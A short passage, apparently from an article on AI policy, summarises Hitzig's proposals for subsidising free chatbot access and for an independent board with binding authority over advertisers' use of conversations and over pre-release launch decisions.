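Hitzig proposes ways to supply it in advance. One is to charge businesses that use AI for valuable work a surcharge that subsidises free access for everyone else. This would reduce the need for ads and so lower the cost of making a chatbot less habit-forming. Another is a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how advertisers can use people's conversations. She cites Meta's Oversight Board, whose content rulings Meta must follow, as a partial precedent, but acknowledges that critics doubt its effectiveness.

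To deal with the problems in this comparison, a board like hers would have to cover launch decisions as well as data. Before each release, for example, it could decide which test results would stop the launch, such as a rise in the share of answers that encourage dependence. Developers already set some such limits for themselves, but Anthropic's new policy shows that a company can rewrite its own limits when they become expensive.
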